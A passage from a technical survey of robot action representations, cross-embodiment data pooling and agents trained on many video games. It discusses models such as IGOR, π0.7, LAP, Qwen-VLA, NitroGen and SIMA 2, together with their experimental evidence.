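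In Aggarwal and Welleck's test, the model that wrote actions as text succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 59% for π0.5. It also kept up with the simulation. It received a new camera image every second and either wrote an action or waited. Writing an action took about 400 milliseconds on average, and the model was idle 70% of the time because one action could cover more than a second.

But both models failed more than 40% of the time, so these two simulated tasks don't show how they would compare at a reliability that users would accept. The slow pace also favoured text. At 50 separate commands a second, a model writing actions as text would have to produce hundreds of numbers a second, which is the problem that FAST and action heads were designed to solve.

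### Latent actions from video

Tokens and flow matching both need recordings of the commands that produced a movement, and most video has none. A latent action, a short code that a network learns to represent the change between two video frames, can stand in for the missing command. Researchers first recovered such codes from simple two-dimensional games, where each code corresponded to a button. *IGOR* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to videos of people and robots.

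IGOR trains two networks together. An inverse model takes the video up to and including the next frame and outputs a code. A forward model takes only the current frame and the code, and reconstructs the next frame. Training reduces the difference between the reconstruction and the real frame.

The code is deliberately too small to contain a copy of the next frame. It consists of four symbols from a list of 32, which allows about a million different codes (32⁴). The networks therefore have to use the code for what changed, such as an object moving left, and take everything else from the current frame. The two networks also receive differently cropped images, which discourages codes that only record which pixels changed. If this works, a person's hand opening a drawer and a gripper opening one should have similar codes.

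Chen and colleagues trained IGOR on about 2 million clips of people and 0.8 million robot recordings with the commands removed. They then trained a policy to predict the next code from the images and an instruction. Another network learned to turn each code into three seven-number commands for one robot, using 1% of a robot dataset. In a simulator, this pretraining improved the robot's performance when robot data was scarce. The researchers also applied codes from a video of a person to the first frame of a robot video, which generated a video of the robot arm making the person's movement.

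Those videos suggest that the codes capture something people and robots share, but a plausible video is much weaker evidence than a robot succeeding at a task. The codes can also pick up irrelevant changes, such as camera movement, so Chen and colleagues removed shaky clips and stabilised the others. The codes probably also miss force, which a camera can't measure.

Each body also needs its own translation from latent action codes to commands. Newer methods keep this separate step. According to *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), DreamDojo uses latent actions to pretrain a world model on first-person video of people, then adapts it to a robot's real commands. Learning the translation may take far less robot data than learning the whole task.

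### Deciding fast enough

A command must arrive in time as well as in a suitable format. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, estimated that controlling a robot's legs in real time would take a decision about every 12 milliseconds. Without extended reasoning, the general-purpose models tested took 2.5 to 5 seconds per decision. That was about 200 to 400 times too slow, so the researchers paused the simulator while a model computed its next leg command. These are rough figures from mid-2026, taken from ordinary use of the models over the internet.

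Action chunks help a model control motors that need commands more often than the model can run. π0 outputs chunks of 50 commands, which is one second of movement for its faster robots. These robots carry out 25 commands before requesting a new chunk, so the model runs only twice a second while the motors receive 50 commands a second.

The disadvantage is that the robot can't react in the middle of a chunk. If a cup slips just after π0 has received its camera images, the robot carries on as planned for up to half a second. Shorter chunks allow faster reactions, but they make the robot more likely to switch plans partway through a movement. One chunk may start to move the arm over an obstacle and the next may send it under, so the arm jerks as it switches.

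*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes a way to compute the next chunk while the robot is still moving. Suppose the robot needs a command every 20 milliseconds and the model needs 100 to compute a chunk. Five commands from the old chunk will run before the new one is ready, so the method fixes those five in advance. Flow matching then fills in the rest, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. The new chunk stays close to the old plan at first and can gradually depart from it. With this method, π0.5 could light a match using two real robot arms even when the delay exceeded 300 milliseconds. The robot also completed the same movement 20% faster than when it stopped to wait for each chunk.

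The robot also moves during the delay. *VLASH* (2025) corrects for this by training the model with the position the robot will be in when the new commands begin. Models that output tokens can also compute commands ahead of time. But *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) points out that an uninterrupted stream of commands doesn't guarantee success, since the commands may still be jerky or based on old observations.

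Chunks alone can't make up for a delay of several seconds in a walking robot. At 83 commands a second, a model that takes 2.5 seconds would have to plan over 200 commands without feedback on their effects, and the robot would probably fall long before the last one. A low-level controller solves this by keeping the robot balanced. In Berman and colleagues' navigation tests, the general-purpose model set only a four-legged robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds, and a small pretrained policy converted those three numbers into leg movements.

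*Pixel* (2026) describes a robot that combines both techniques. Its model computes new chunks in the background while the robot works through a queue of earlier commands. A separate controller moves the whole body towards the current target and holds it in place if the queue runs out.

Low-level controllers also make bodies look more alike to the model. Any walking robot that accepts a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate takes the same commands from the model, whether it has two legs or four. But the model can then use only the movements the controller offers. A robot whose controller only walks can't use a foot to hold a door open, even if the model predicts this would help.

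### Memory, the body and touch

A shared model also needs inputs that suit every body and task. Durante and colleagues gave their model four video frames for robot tasks and nine for games. Their robots worked at a table where the current image showed nearly everything, while a game player must remember what is no longer visible. These frame counts suited those particular tasks, and a robot that searches a house would need more frames than either.

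A long history helps only if the model can use it. While general-purpose models controlled a robot arm, Berman and colleagues deleted most of the earlier images and actions, keeping only the first ten turns and the last six or twelve. Only one model did significantly worse, and some did better, so the models were mostly relying on the last few steps. They also consistently failed at navigation tasks that required keeping track of places over a long period, so a larger memory alone would not have fixed the problem.

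Knowing the position of its own body helps a model choose the right command. In the same navigation tests, the researchers added a compass that gave the robot's heading in degrees, and every configuration they tested improved. Most extra images, such as a map of distances, made little difference. The compass helped more because the models had trouble working out which way they were facing.

VLAs receive information about the robot's body in different ways. π0 takes the joint angles as a list of numbers and passes them through a small extra layer. π0.5 receives them as text in the prompt. *VLASH* argues that this makes it harder for the model to learn how the numbers relate to each other. But text is more flexible, since it can name the joints and describe a body of any size. Qwen-VLA, for example, receives a written description of the robot it controls.

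A model could take in touch and force readings the same way it takes in joint angles, but π0 receives only camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint positions. Berman and colleagues gave general-purpose models readings from force sensors in the gripper after each movement. Because touch recordings are scarce, a model trained on many robots would have to handle missing readings. π0 marks images as absent when a robot has fewer cameras than the others, and a model could do the same for missing touch readings.

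If a robot can't react for half a second while it executes an action chunk, it can't use touch to stop a glass from slipping, however good its sensors are. These corrections probably have to come from the low-level controller, or from a fast part of the network that receives the touch readings directly.

### Predicting video and actions together

A VLA can choose an action without predicting what the action will do. Dreamer 4 had a world model for such predictions, but used it to train a separate policy. A world-action model does both jobs in one network. It receives observations and an instruction, and outputs a short video of what should happen next along with the actions that should make it happen. If v is the future video, the rules of probability divide this into two parts:

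p(v, a | o, g, e) = p(v | o, g, e) × p(a | v, o, g, e)

Choosing a robot's actions can be split into two parts, predicting how the scene will change as the robot performs the task and finding the commands that would produce that change. Ordinary video can help train the first part because that part needs no record of commands, while the second needs robot data. *SWAM* (2026), for example, starts from a pretrained video model and trains it to predict both the scene changes and the commands.

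Many of these models use the same principle as flow matching. Training mixes noise into a video and its recorded actions, and the network learns to recover both. If a clip comes without actions, only the video counts towards the training error. This lets one network learn from both robot recordings and videos of people (*Neuro Inspired Robotics*, 2026).

Some models use separate amounts of noise for the video and the actions, so the same network can do three tasks. Given clean actions and a noisy video, it predicts what the actions will do. Given a clean video and noisy actions, it infers the actions that produced it. If both start as noise, it plans a movement and its result together.

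Alternatively, one network can generate the video first, and a second can infer the actions from it. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) notes that the two networks can then learn from different data. Many robots could share the first network, and each could have its own second network. But if the video shows a movement that the robot can't make, the second network has no good commands to output.

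Generating video adds delay when time is already short. Two recent models, DreamZero and LingBot-VA, predict video while they control the robot. LingBot-VA also stores its processed history, so it can use information from earlier events without recomputing everything. According to *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026), Fast-WAM predicts video only during training and outputs just the actions when in use. If this works equally well, predicting video helps mainly through what the network learns from it, and the robot doesn't need the predictions while it acts. A second 2026 survey titled *Physical AI* describes the real-world evidence for this as limited.

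During control, Cosmos Policy proposes several actions, predicts the outcome of each and uses the predictions to choose between them. Fast-WAM gives up this use of prediction. Comparing outcomes first could prevent mistakes that are hard to undo, such as knocking over a full glass, but only if the model predicts the spill. How far ahead a model should predict also depends on what it is predicting. *ZimaBlue* (2026) observes that many world-action models predict video and motor commands over the same short period, although a change in the scene may take seconds and a motor correction only a fraction of a second.

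A convincing video can also be physically wrong. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* reports that leading video generators understand physics poorly, and that the realism of their videos is a poor indicator of how well they understand it. A video might show a cup rising smoothly even though the gripper never touches it. A robot that followed the matching commands would miss the cup. The risk grows if the model learns from its own predictions, a possibility that *EVO-WAM* (2026) raises because each generated video comes with its actions. Without a check against the real world, the failed grasp would enter the training data as a success.

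## Experiments that pool data from many robot bodies

A common format for actions lets engineers train one network on recordings from many robots. Experiments since 2023 have had mixed results on whether this network controls each robot better than one trained on that robot alone, partly because few of them isolate the effect of the extra robot bodies.

### What a fair comparison needs

The basic test is to train the same network with and without other robots' recordings, keep everything else equal, and compare the two versions on one robot arm. The pooled network still learns from more recordings in total. To control for this, a third network is trained on the arm's own recordings plus as many extra ones from the same arm as the pooled network got from other robots. If 900 recordings from other robots help as much as 900 more from the arm itself, the difference between bodies doesn't make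 the recordings less useful. If they help half as much, pooling may still be worthwhile because the other robots' data already exists.

Showing that a variety of bodies matters takes another experiment, which keeps the total number of recordings fixed and spreads them over one, three or ten robots. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) instead pretrains a model on a million recordings from a single robot, the AgiBot G1, and then adapts it to three quite different robots. Whatever transfers in such a test cannot come from a variety of bodies in the pretraining data.

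Robot trials are slow, and results from a small number of them depend heavily on chance. If two policies each get 20 trials and succeed about half the time, their success rates have to differ by about 30 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 100 trials each, a difference of about 14 points is enough.

### Pooling alone often adds little

The first large attempt at pooling was Open X-Embodiment (2023), a collaboration that combined recordings from a few dozen types of robot. CrossFormer (2024) went further and trained one policy for arms and for navigating, walking and flying robots. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (Sridhar, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Open X-Embodiment had some success in transferring skills between robots, but that the pooled policies in both projects often did not do significantly better than policies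 trained only on the target robot's data. Equal performance has some practical value, since one network can replace several, but it doesn't show that robots benefit from each other's data.

Sridhar and colleagues' own experiments come close to the fair comparison. They built a benchmark of simulated kitchens with four tasks, such as moving an object from the counter to the sink or turning a mug the right way up. Three arms supplied the pooled data, with either 300 or 1,000 demonstrations per arm for each task. Three other robots served as targets, with only 50 demonstrations per task. The team compared training on the target robot's demonstrations alone, on those plus the pooled data, and on those plus 900 more per task from the target robot itself. Each test consisted of 100 attempts.

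They then repeated part of the experiment on two real arms, a Franka Research 3 and a ViperX 300 S. The models trained on 3,000 simulated demonstrations per task from the three source arms, then adapted to the real arms with 50 real demonstrations per task. This raised progress on the tasks by 7% compared with training on the real demonstrations alone. Each combination of robot and task was tested with only 10 to 30 attempts, so a gain that small could be chance.

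One explanation is that the pooled data had the wrong kind of variety. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, tested this in simulation by changing the gripper's shape, the robot's appearance and the camera's position one at a time. A broad mixture of data was the best preparation for a new camera position but helped far less when the robot had a different shape. The biggest gains for a different shape came from paired demonstrations, in which two robots do matching things, such as the same task in the same scene. On real robots, Yang and colleagues improved transfer by an average of 22.5% over large unpaired datasets by changing only which demonstrations they included.

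Paired demonstrations make it easier for the network to learn which differences between two recordings are due to the robot, but somebody has to plan and record them. Datasets that different laboratories collected for their own purposes will contain few such pairs, so this result is rather discouraging for anyone who hoped to improve a robot by adding whatever public data exists.

### Describing movements in terms that bodies share

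If pairs are missing, a training target that looks the same for every robot might serve a similar purpose. Sridhar and colleagues tried three such targets: a box around each object the robot should handle, a phrase such as "move left and down", and the path the gripper would trace across the camera image. Two arms with different joints need different commands to lift a mug, but their grippers trace much the same path. The network learned to predict these targets as well as the commands. When it controlled a robot, it output the commands directly, because predicting a target first brought little extra benefit.

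The descriptions made the pooled data far more useful. If the reported percentages are differences in points, the changes in task progress on the real arms were:

| Training data | Commands only | Commands and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Real arms' own data | baseline | +8 |
| Own data plus simulated data from three other arms | +7 | +35 |

The other arms' data therefore added about 7 points without the descriptions and 27 with them. Some of that gain may have little to do with bodies. The pooled data came from a simulator, so the descriptions also had to compensate for differences between simulated and real images. The pooled models also learned from both real arms at once.

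The simulated tests avoid these complications and include the comparison with extra data from the same robot. When the network used the descriptions, 3,000 demonstrations per task from other arms often did as well as 900 from the target robot, or better. This held for two target robots whose gripper also appeared in the pooled data, but the pooled data fell well short for the third, whose gripper none of the source arms used. The simulated robots also shared a controller, a command format and the same range of camera positions, which makes this a favourable case for pooling. On the tap-turning task, where there was less variety to learn, the descriptions helped most when the network had only the target robot's data.

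Of the three descriptions, the gripper's path helped most, followed by the phrases. *LAP* (Zha, Hancock et al., 2026) bases a whole training method on phrases. Its software adds up the movement in a short stretch of recorded robot commands and writes the total in words. If the gripper moved 63 mm forward and 20 mm left, the result is roughly "move forward 6 cm, move left 2 cm". The software gives rotations in whole degrees and adds a final phrase for whether the gripper opens or closes. The conversion follows fixed rules, so nobody has to label anything. Half of the phrases use directions relative to the robot's base and half relative to the gripper, and the prompt specifies which.

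Phrases rounded to the nearest centimetre are too coarse for delicate work, and generating them takes too long for real-time control. LAP therefore also has an action head, which learns the exact commands by flow matching. During training, the large image-and-text model learns from the phrases, and the action head's errors do not change it. When the robot moves, only the action head produces output, and it can do so 25 times a second. The phrases are meant to let a pretrained model learn about movement in a form it already knows, so it loses less of its general knowledge.

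Zha and colleagues compared LAP with three models that had the same architecture and training data but represented actions differently. One used FAST tokens, another gave the image-and-text model no training on actions, and a third wrote commands as numbers, as VLA-0 does. They tested the models on three robots absent from the training data: a Franka arm with a new gripper and camera mounting, a six-joint YAM arm and a seven-joint Kinova arm. Each robot had two tasks, such as pouring from a bowl or pulling a tissue from a box, with 20 trials per task.

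LAP succeeded in over 50% of these trials on average, about twice the rate of the best alternative. With 120 trials per model, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Five publicly released VLAs, including two versions of π0.5, never succeeded on the new robots. On a robot that was in the training data, LAP's lead over the FAST model and the model without action training shrank to about 15 points. The model that wrote numbers as text learned to output almost no movement, which Zha and colleagues attribute to the noise in a large mixed dataset. VLA-0's good results with plain numbers may therefore depend on cleaner data.

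All four models learned from the same collection of robots, so the experiment did not test whether a more varied collection would have been better. It does show that the form of the actions can determine whether pooled data helps a model control a new body. The new bodies were fairly similar to the ones in the training data. All were single arms, and one was a familiar arm with a different hand. Harder tasks still required demonstrations on the new robot, though fewer of them. On the YAM arm, LAP got about halfway through hanging a roll of tape on a rack after training on 20 demonstrations, and the other models needed about 2.5 times as many to get that far.

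### Telling the network which body it has

A network can also receive a description of the robot's body as an input, the e in π(a | o, g, e). *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, traces this idea to a 2018 policy that received a list of numbers describing a robot's joints and masses and could control arms it had not trained on. Other researchers built the body into the network itself, with one module per joint or limb and messages passing between neighbouring parts. In 2021, Kurin and colleagues found that an ordinary transformer, which lets every limb exchange information with every other directly, did as well as these modular networks or better, because their messages had to pass through too many parts to cross the body. According to the review, researchers tested almost all of these policies only in simulation.

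*Qwen-VLA* (2026), from the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, describes each robot to the model in plain text. Before each task, the prompt lists the robot's name, whether it has one arm or two, and any waist or wheeled base. It also includes how many commands the robot takes per second and how many the model should produce. The outputs stay in each robot's own format. Some datasets use joint angles and others use gripper movements, and the model pads the shorter commands to a common length. This avoids converting about ten kinds of robot to one standard, but the model must learn what each number means for each robot.

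The Qwen team first trained the action head without images, so it had to produce plausible movements from only the task and the description of the body. The team reasoned that a randomly initialised action head would otherwise have to learn how robots move and how to use images at the same time. In full training, about 74% of the data came from robot arms and hands, 7.5% from navigation and 6% from video of people, with smaller amounts of simulated and image-and-text data.

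The finished model handles an unusual range of tasks. It scored 97.9% on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated arm tasks, and succeeded on 59.6% of routes in RxR, a test of following spoken-style directions through buildings. On a real two-armed ALOHA robot, it averaged 76.9% under unfamiliar conditions such as new backgrounds and lighting. One network can evidently control quite different bodies without averaging their actions together. But it is impossible to tell from a high score alone whether navigation data or other arms' data raised it, lowered it or made no difference.

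The text template also omits the length of the arm, the order of the joints and the strength of the motors, so the model has to associate these with the robot's name. It can't infer them from the name of a new robot. Camera images may not help much either, because two robots can look alike and still respond differently to the same command, as *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) points out.

### Treating people as another robot

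People handle objects all day, and researchers can train a network on recordings of them by treating a person as one more body. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) did this with π0.5 in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*. Volunteers and staff can record the data with a camera on the head and one on each wrist, and software then tracks 17 points on each hand. The researchers used the palm, middle finger and ring finger to define a position corresponding to a robot's gripper, which put human and robot movements in the same format. They could not reliably measure how far a hand was open, so the model had to learn from robot data when to grip.

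They recorded 14 hours of people doing four tasks. Each task included something that the robot data lacked, such as a new kitchen or the rule that eggs should go into different cartons by colour. They then fine-tuned π0.5 once on robot data from the most similar task and once on an equal mixture of that data and the human recordings:

| Robot test | Robot data only | Robot and human data |
|---|---|---|
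| Tidying a spice rack in a new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing new kinds of objects from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows are success rates, and the others measure how many objects or eggs the robot put in the right place. This is a clean test of adding another body's data during fine-tuning, although the human recordings had the advantage of showing exactly what the robot data lacked. Kareer and colleagues therefore also tried recordings of the new tasks from the target robot itself. Human data did nearly as well as these recordings on the eggs and the dresser, but the robot's own data was clearly better on the table-clearing task. For that task, they also collected 400 demonstrations on a different robot arm, a UR5, which helped but, like the human data, did not match recordings from the target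 robot.

The human data helped the robot learn both what to do, for example that brown eggs belong in one carton, and how to do it. The researchers tested this on the spice rack and dresser tasks, where one part of the system chooses the next step in words and another carries it out. Giving the human data to both parts worked better than giving it to only one. When only the part that chooses steps had it, the robot sometimes misunderstood a correct instruction and reached for a bottle it had already put away.

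Their main finding was that human data helped only when the model had been pretrained on sufficiently varied robot data. They repeated the experiment with no robot pretraining, with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the variety of scenes and tasks available for the target robots, and then with data from many other robots added. At 0% and 25%, human data brought no benefit. On the dresser task, it brought none even at 50% and may have made the robot worse. The gains became large with more varied pretraining, and were largest when it included data from the other robots.

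Most of the improvement appeared while the pretraining data still came only from the target robots, so variety of scenes and tasks was enough to produce it. The result therefore doesn't establish that training on a variety of bodies teaches a model to learn from new ones. The last step added both bodies and hours of data, and either could explain the further gain. Kareer and colleagues also found that the model's internal representations of human and robot recordings overlapped more as pretraining became more varied. They suggest that this overlap makes the transfer possible, which is plausible, although overlap and transfer could also increase together without one causing the other.

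### Folding shirts on arms without folding data

In a more demanding test, a robot has to do a dexterous task that only other robots have demonstrated. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test of a VLA with about 5 billion parameters, the successor to π0.5. Most of the folding demonstrations in its training data came from a small pair of lightweight arms. The test used a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier and stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge. The training data contained no folding of any kind with the UR5e pair.

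The training data did contain other tasks on the same arms. Ai and colleagues had used the pair to record packing a bag into a backpack and organising plastic food containers. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's announcement of the model, lists the pair among the robot bodies with the least training data. The model therefore had some experience of moving these arms and had to combine it with folding learned elsewhere. This new combination of robot and task was a less severe test than LAP's, where the robots themselves were new.

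The model folded a T-shirt successfully in 80% of attempts. Ai and colleagues asked ten of their most experienced operators to do the same by remote control. The operators knew how to fold shirts with the smaller arms but had never tried it with the large ones, and each made three attempts without practice. They succeeded 80.6% of the time. (Thirty attempts cannot produce exactly that figure, so one of the reported numbers is probably slightly wrong.) On a finer score for partial progress, the operators scored 90.9% and the model 85.6%. With thirty attempts, the margin of error is roughly 14 points either way, so the comparison shows only that the model is about as good as an expert's first tries. Operators would presumably improve with practice on the large arms.

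π0.7 adapted its grasp to the larger robot instead of just replaying the smaller robot's movements. Operators of the small arms often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but on the large arms π0.7 grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits their shape better. A second network generated images of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, with the large arms in view, and folding worked noticeably better with these images.

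This result is good evidence of positive transfer even though the researchers did not train a second model for comparison. A model trained only on the UR5e pair's recordings would have had no folding demonstrations to learn from, so the skill must have come from other bodies, mainly the small arms and perhaps also videos of people. The result does not establish how many bodies are needed. Data from one robot that folds, plus a little from the large arms, might have been enough. Training a model on just those two would show whether the rest of the collection contributed anything.

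Results on simpler tasks suggest where transfer fails. All of the company's recent models could set a table with a robot that had no data for the task, using demonstrations from several other kinds of robot. When the backpack and container tasks moved from the large arms to the small ones, π0.5 failed but π0.6 and π0.7 did not. π0.7 did much better than both earlier models at bagging a shirt with one large arm after demonstrations by two small ones. Since the three models differ in data, design and prompts, the improvement has no single clear cause. In the older models, commanding gripper positions worked no better than commanding joint angles, although gripper positions mean much the same on every arm. Gripper coordinates also did not help in LAP without a better way to represent the movement.

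Across all their tests, Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60% to 80% for new tasks and new combinations of task and robot, compared with more than 90% for many familiar ones. They also concede that nobody can be sure what is new to a model trained on so much data, because the collection may include a related skill under another label.

### More data or more bodies

The largest pooled collections also contain the most data, which makes it easy to credit variety with the effects of quantity. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, contains some of the most detailed measurements of quantity. The company had 270,000 hours of real manipulation data from homes, warehouses and workplaces, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. It pretrained models on different amounts of this data, fine-tuned them on 16 sets of tasks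 and measured how far their predicted actions were from the recorded ones. The error followed a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here D is the amount of pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by 2^(−α). If α were 0.1, a doubling would reduce the error by about 7%. More pretraining also raised success rates on real robots, including when the company used only 5.6 hours of data for the final task.

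A company can use this to estimate what to expect from another 100,000 hours, but not to decide whether those hours should come from one kind of robot or twenty, because none of the measurements varied the number of bodies while keeping the hours fixed. Generalist AI reports that the quality and diversity of data matter more than its volume, based on a comparison of eight pretraining datasets. But those datasets differed in who collected the data and how closely the collectors had to follow set tasks, not in which robot was used. Even among these datasets, mixing did not always help. When the company combined two kinds of data from one partner, the prediction error was about 3% higher than with either kind alone, although the mixture did best on a second measure.

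GEN-0 also suggests that some pooling experiments may have had disappointing results because their networks were too small. Its models with 1 billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data early in training, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. However, Zha and colleagues found that increasing model size isn't always enough. With LAP's phrases, prediction improved steadily as models grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters, but with FAST tokens on the same data, it levelled off and then got worse.

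Poor demonstrations can also cancel the benefit of more data. Ai and colleagues sorted their recordings of laundry folding by speed and quality, then trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100%. With ordinary training, adding weaker demonstrations could make the robot worse. When they labeled each recording with its speed, quality and mistakes, the model kept improving, and they could then ask it for fast work of the highest quality. A drop in performance after pooling may therefore be due to careless demonstrations rather than the shape of the robots.

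Ai and colleagues also tested the effect of task variety, using the kind of experiment that the question about bodies needs. They trained one model without the 20% of their data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. Both models had the same amount of training data, but the one without the most varied tasks did much worse on new tasks. The equivalent experiment for bodies would remove recordings of the rarest robots from one model's training data and an equal amount of randomly chosen recordings from the other's.

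*Intelligence Across Embodiments* reports that, for walking robots, adding new bodies led to broader generalisation than adding more data from the same ones. Researchers usually train walking policies in simulation, where adding a body takes little more than a new file. With real arms, each new body requires them to build, calibrate and maintain another machine and record more expert demonstrations.

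The Qwen team's data could support a first version of the experiment for arms. For the training stage without images, the team generated about 200,000 movements for each combination of six kinds of task and six robot arms, or 7.2 million in all. A researcher could train several models on the same number of movements, drawn from one to five of the arms, and test each model on the sixth. Because the recordings contain no images or simulated contact, the result would cover only how arms move through space, and not how they handle objects, which is more expensive to study.

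## Agents trained on many video games

Adding a game to a training set is far easier than adding a robot, since it mostly means finding more recordings. Researchers have therefore trained single networks on hundreds of games, and can test whether the resulting agents can act in a new one.

A new level of a familiar game is an easier test than a new game. *Stack more levels* (2026) describes Mario agents trained by reinforcement learning and tested on 1,000 unseen levels. One agent won 9% of these levels after training on 100 levels and 65% after training on 50,000. *Lumine* (2025) reports that an agent trained on Genshin Impact, an open-world adventure game, had a success rate above 80% on short tasks in that game. In both cases the agent had already trained with the game's controls, menus and rules, all of which can change in a new game.

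### Turning gameplay into training data

Behaviour cloning needs a record of what the player pressed at each moment, and the most accurate way to get one is to record the inputs directly. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent from ByteDance that learned from more than 20,000 hours of play in over 500 games. Software captured the screen, keyboard and mouse while many of the players thought aloud. Because of small delays, the recorder attached some key presses to frames that came after them. Those frames already show the effect of the key press, so a network trained on them learns to identify past actions instead of choosing the next one. The team corrected the delays by matching the cursor's movement on the screen to the recorded mouse signals.

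Most gameplay video online has no such record, but some players show a picture of their gamepad in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 71,000 hours of video with these displays. Their software found the gamepad by comparing each video with about 300 templates, and a network then read the buttons and sticks. On test recordings with known inputs, the network read the buttons with 96% accuracy and the sticks with an R² of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers masked the gamepad display so that the agent could not copy from it. They also dropped stretches in which the player did little, which left 40,000 hours.

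For video without a gamepad display, an inverse dynamics model can infer each action from the frames before and after it. If the view swings left in the next frame, for example, the player must have moved the mouse left. Predicting actions is harder for a policy, which has to choose each one before the view moves. The inverse model can therefore be trained on a limited amount of recorded play and then used to label a much larger collection. OpenAI's VPT (Video PreTraining, 2022), which introduced this method for large-scale game training, labelled 70,000 hours of Minecraft video, filtered from 270,000. IGOR's inverse model works on the same principle but outputs learned codes instead of real key presses.

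Two recent projects mostly do without human players. *Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used coding agents to write programs that play games. Each program reads object positions from the game's internal state and responds with ordinary key presses, which become training data for an agent that sees only the screen. Liu and colleagues compared scripted play with human play on the same Minecraft tasks, using about 8.7 hours of each. On new tasks, the network trained on scripted play succeeded 10 to 18 percentage points more often than the one trained on human play, so the number of hours in a dataset is a poor guide to its value.

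### NitroGen's 52% improvement

NitroGen is a network with 500 million parameters that learned by behaviour cloning from video of more than 1,000 games. It receives one small screen image and uses flow matching to produce the next 16 actions. Every game uses the same gamepad format, with 16 on/off buttons and four numbers for the positions of the two sticks. NitroGen cannot follow instructions or make long plans.

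Without fine-tuning on individual games, the network achieved average completion rates between 38% and 62%, depending on the type of game and task. But its training videos may have included parts of some of these games. To test transfer, Magne and colleagues left one game out of the pretraining data and then fine-tuned the network on that game. They compared the result with an identical network trained from scratch on the same recordings with the same amount of compute, and report an improvement of "up to 52%".

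This is a relative figure, meaning the gain divided by the starting rate. A rise from 2% to 3% is a relative improvement of 50%, and so is a rise from 50% to 75%. The completion rates show what happened in the two games they tested:

| Held-out game and test | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on other games | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D action role-playing game, combat | 48.3% | 73.3% | 52% |
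| Same game, navigation | 48.0% | 60.0% | 25% |
| Same game, tasks peculiar to it | 63.3% | 66.6% | 5% |
| Dungeon game, 60 hours of its own data | 48.1% | 53.0% | 10% |
| Dungeon game, 120 hours | 57.8% | 65.6% | 13% |
| Dungeon game, 240 hours | 76.0% | 81.0% | 7% |

The 52% is the best of six results and corresponds to a gain of 25 percentage points. The other gains range from 3 to 12 points. The games were "unseen" only during pretraining, since the network then trained on at least 30 hours of each. In the dungeon game, doubling the game's own data helped more than pretraining on about 40,000 hours of other games. A network trained from scratch on 120 hours of the dungeon game beat a pretrained one given 60 hours, and one trained from scratch on 240 hours beat a pretrained one given 120.

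NitroGen did much worse without any training on the new game. Liu and colleagues cite a mean score of 0.064, on a scale from 0 to 1, for five unfamiliar 3D games from the OmniGameArena benchmark. On the three games for which they also report random play, NitroGen averaged 0.060, compared with 0.032 for random button presses. The test was somewhat unfair because the games come with written instructions, which NitroGen cannot process.

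### SIMA 2 and first-time players

SIMA 2 receives screen images and an instruction, given in words or as a sketch, and writes text that software converts into key presses and mouse movements. It can also write out its reasoning or reply to the user. To make SIMA 2, Google DeepMind trained Gemini Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose model, on seven commercial games and three research simulators. In some of the training recordings, one person gave instructions while another played, so each instruction came before the actions it described. Google DeepMind then trained the model further with reinforcement learning.

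*SIMA 2* reports tests in two games that the team kept out of this training, Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking village-building game. SIMA 2 beat the first SIMA by more than 10 percentage points in each. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for the first SIMA. Gemini's pretraining data probably included a lot about Minecraft. ASKA is a better test of how the agent handles an unfamiliar game because it only came out in 2024.

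DeepMind also tested people who played video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft. It counted only their first attempts, because people learned the basics of a game within two or three tasks. They succeeded in about 32% of attempts in ASKA and 19% in Minecraft, and DeepMind describes SIMA 2 as approaching this level. That is impressive for an agent in a new world, but it is a low standard. The people had the same time limits as the agent and would soon have improved, and the comparison covered only 25 tasks in one game and 16 in the other.

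SIMA 2 can also improve, though it needs further training. In the game ASKA, it practised a fixed set of tasks while a Gemini model scored videos of its attempts. It passed fewer than a quarter of the tasks at first and all of them after several rounds, when its average score exceeded that of experienced players. The same kind of model supplied both the reward and the final scores, so the agent may partly have learned to do whatever that model scores highly. But a version that practised on tasks Gemini generated also got much further in the game itself, and built a shelter within an hour.

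Game training was essential to these results in 2025. Without it, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%. But the training also lowered SIMA 2's scores relative to the original model, by 8% in coding, 15% in mathematics and 20% in science. DeepMind calls this a minor regression, but it matters to anyone who wants one model to do everything.

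### Which skills carry over

Jiang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training on many games prepares an agent for new ones. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a general image-and-text model, on 518 browser games and tested it on 50 others before and after the training. Its average progress towards the goal rose from 14.3% to 31.2%. On GameWorld, a separate set of 34 browser games, it rose from 30.0% to 53.1%.

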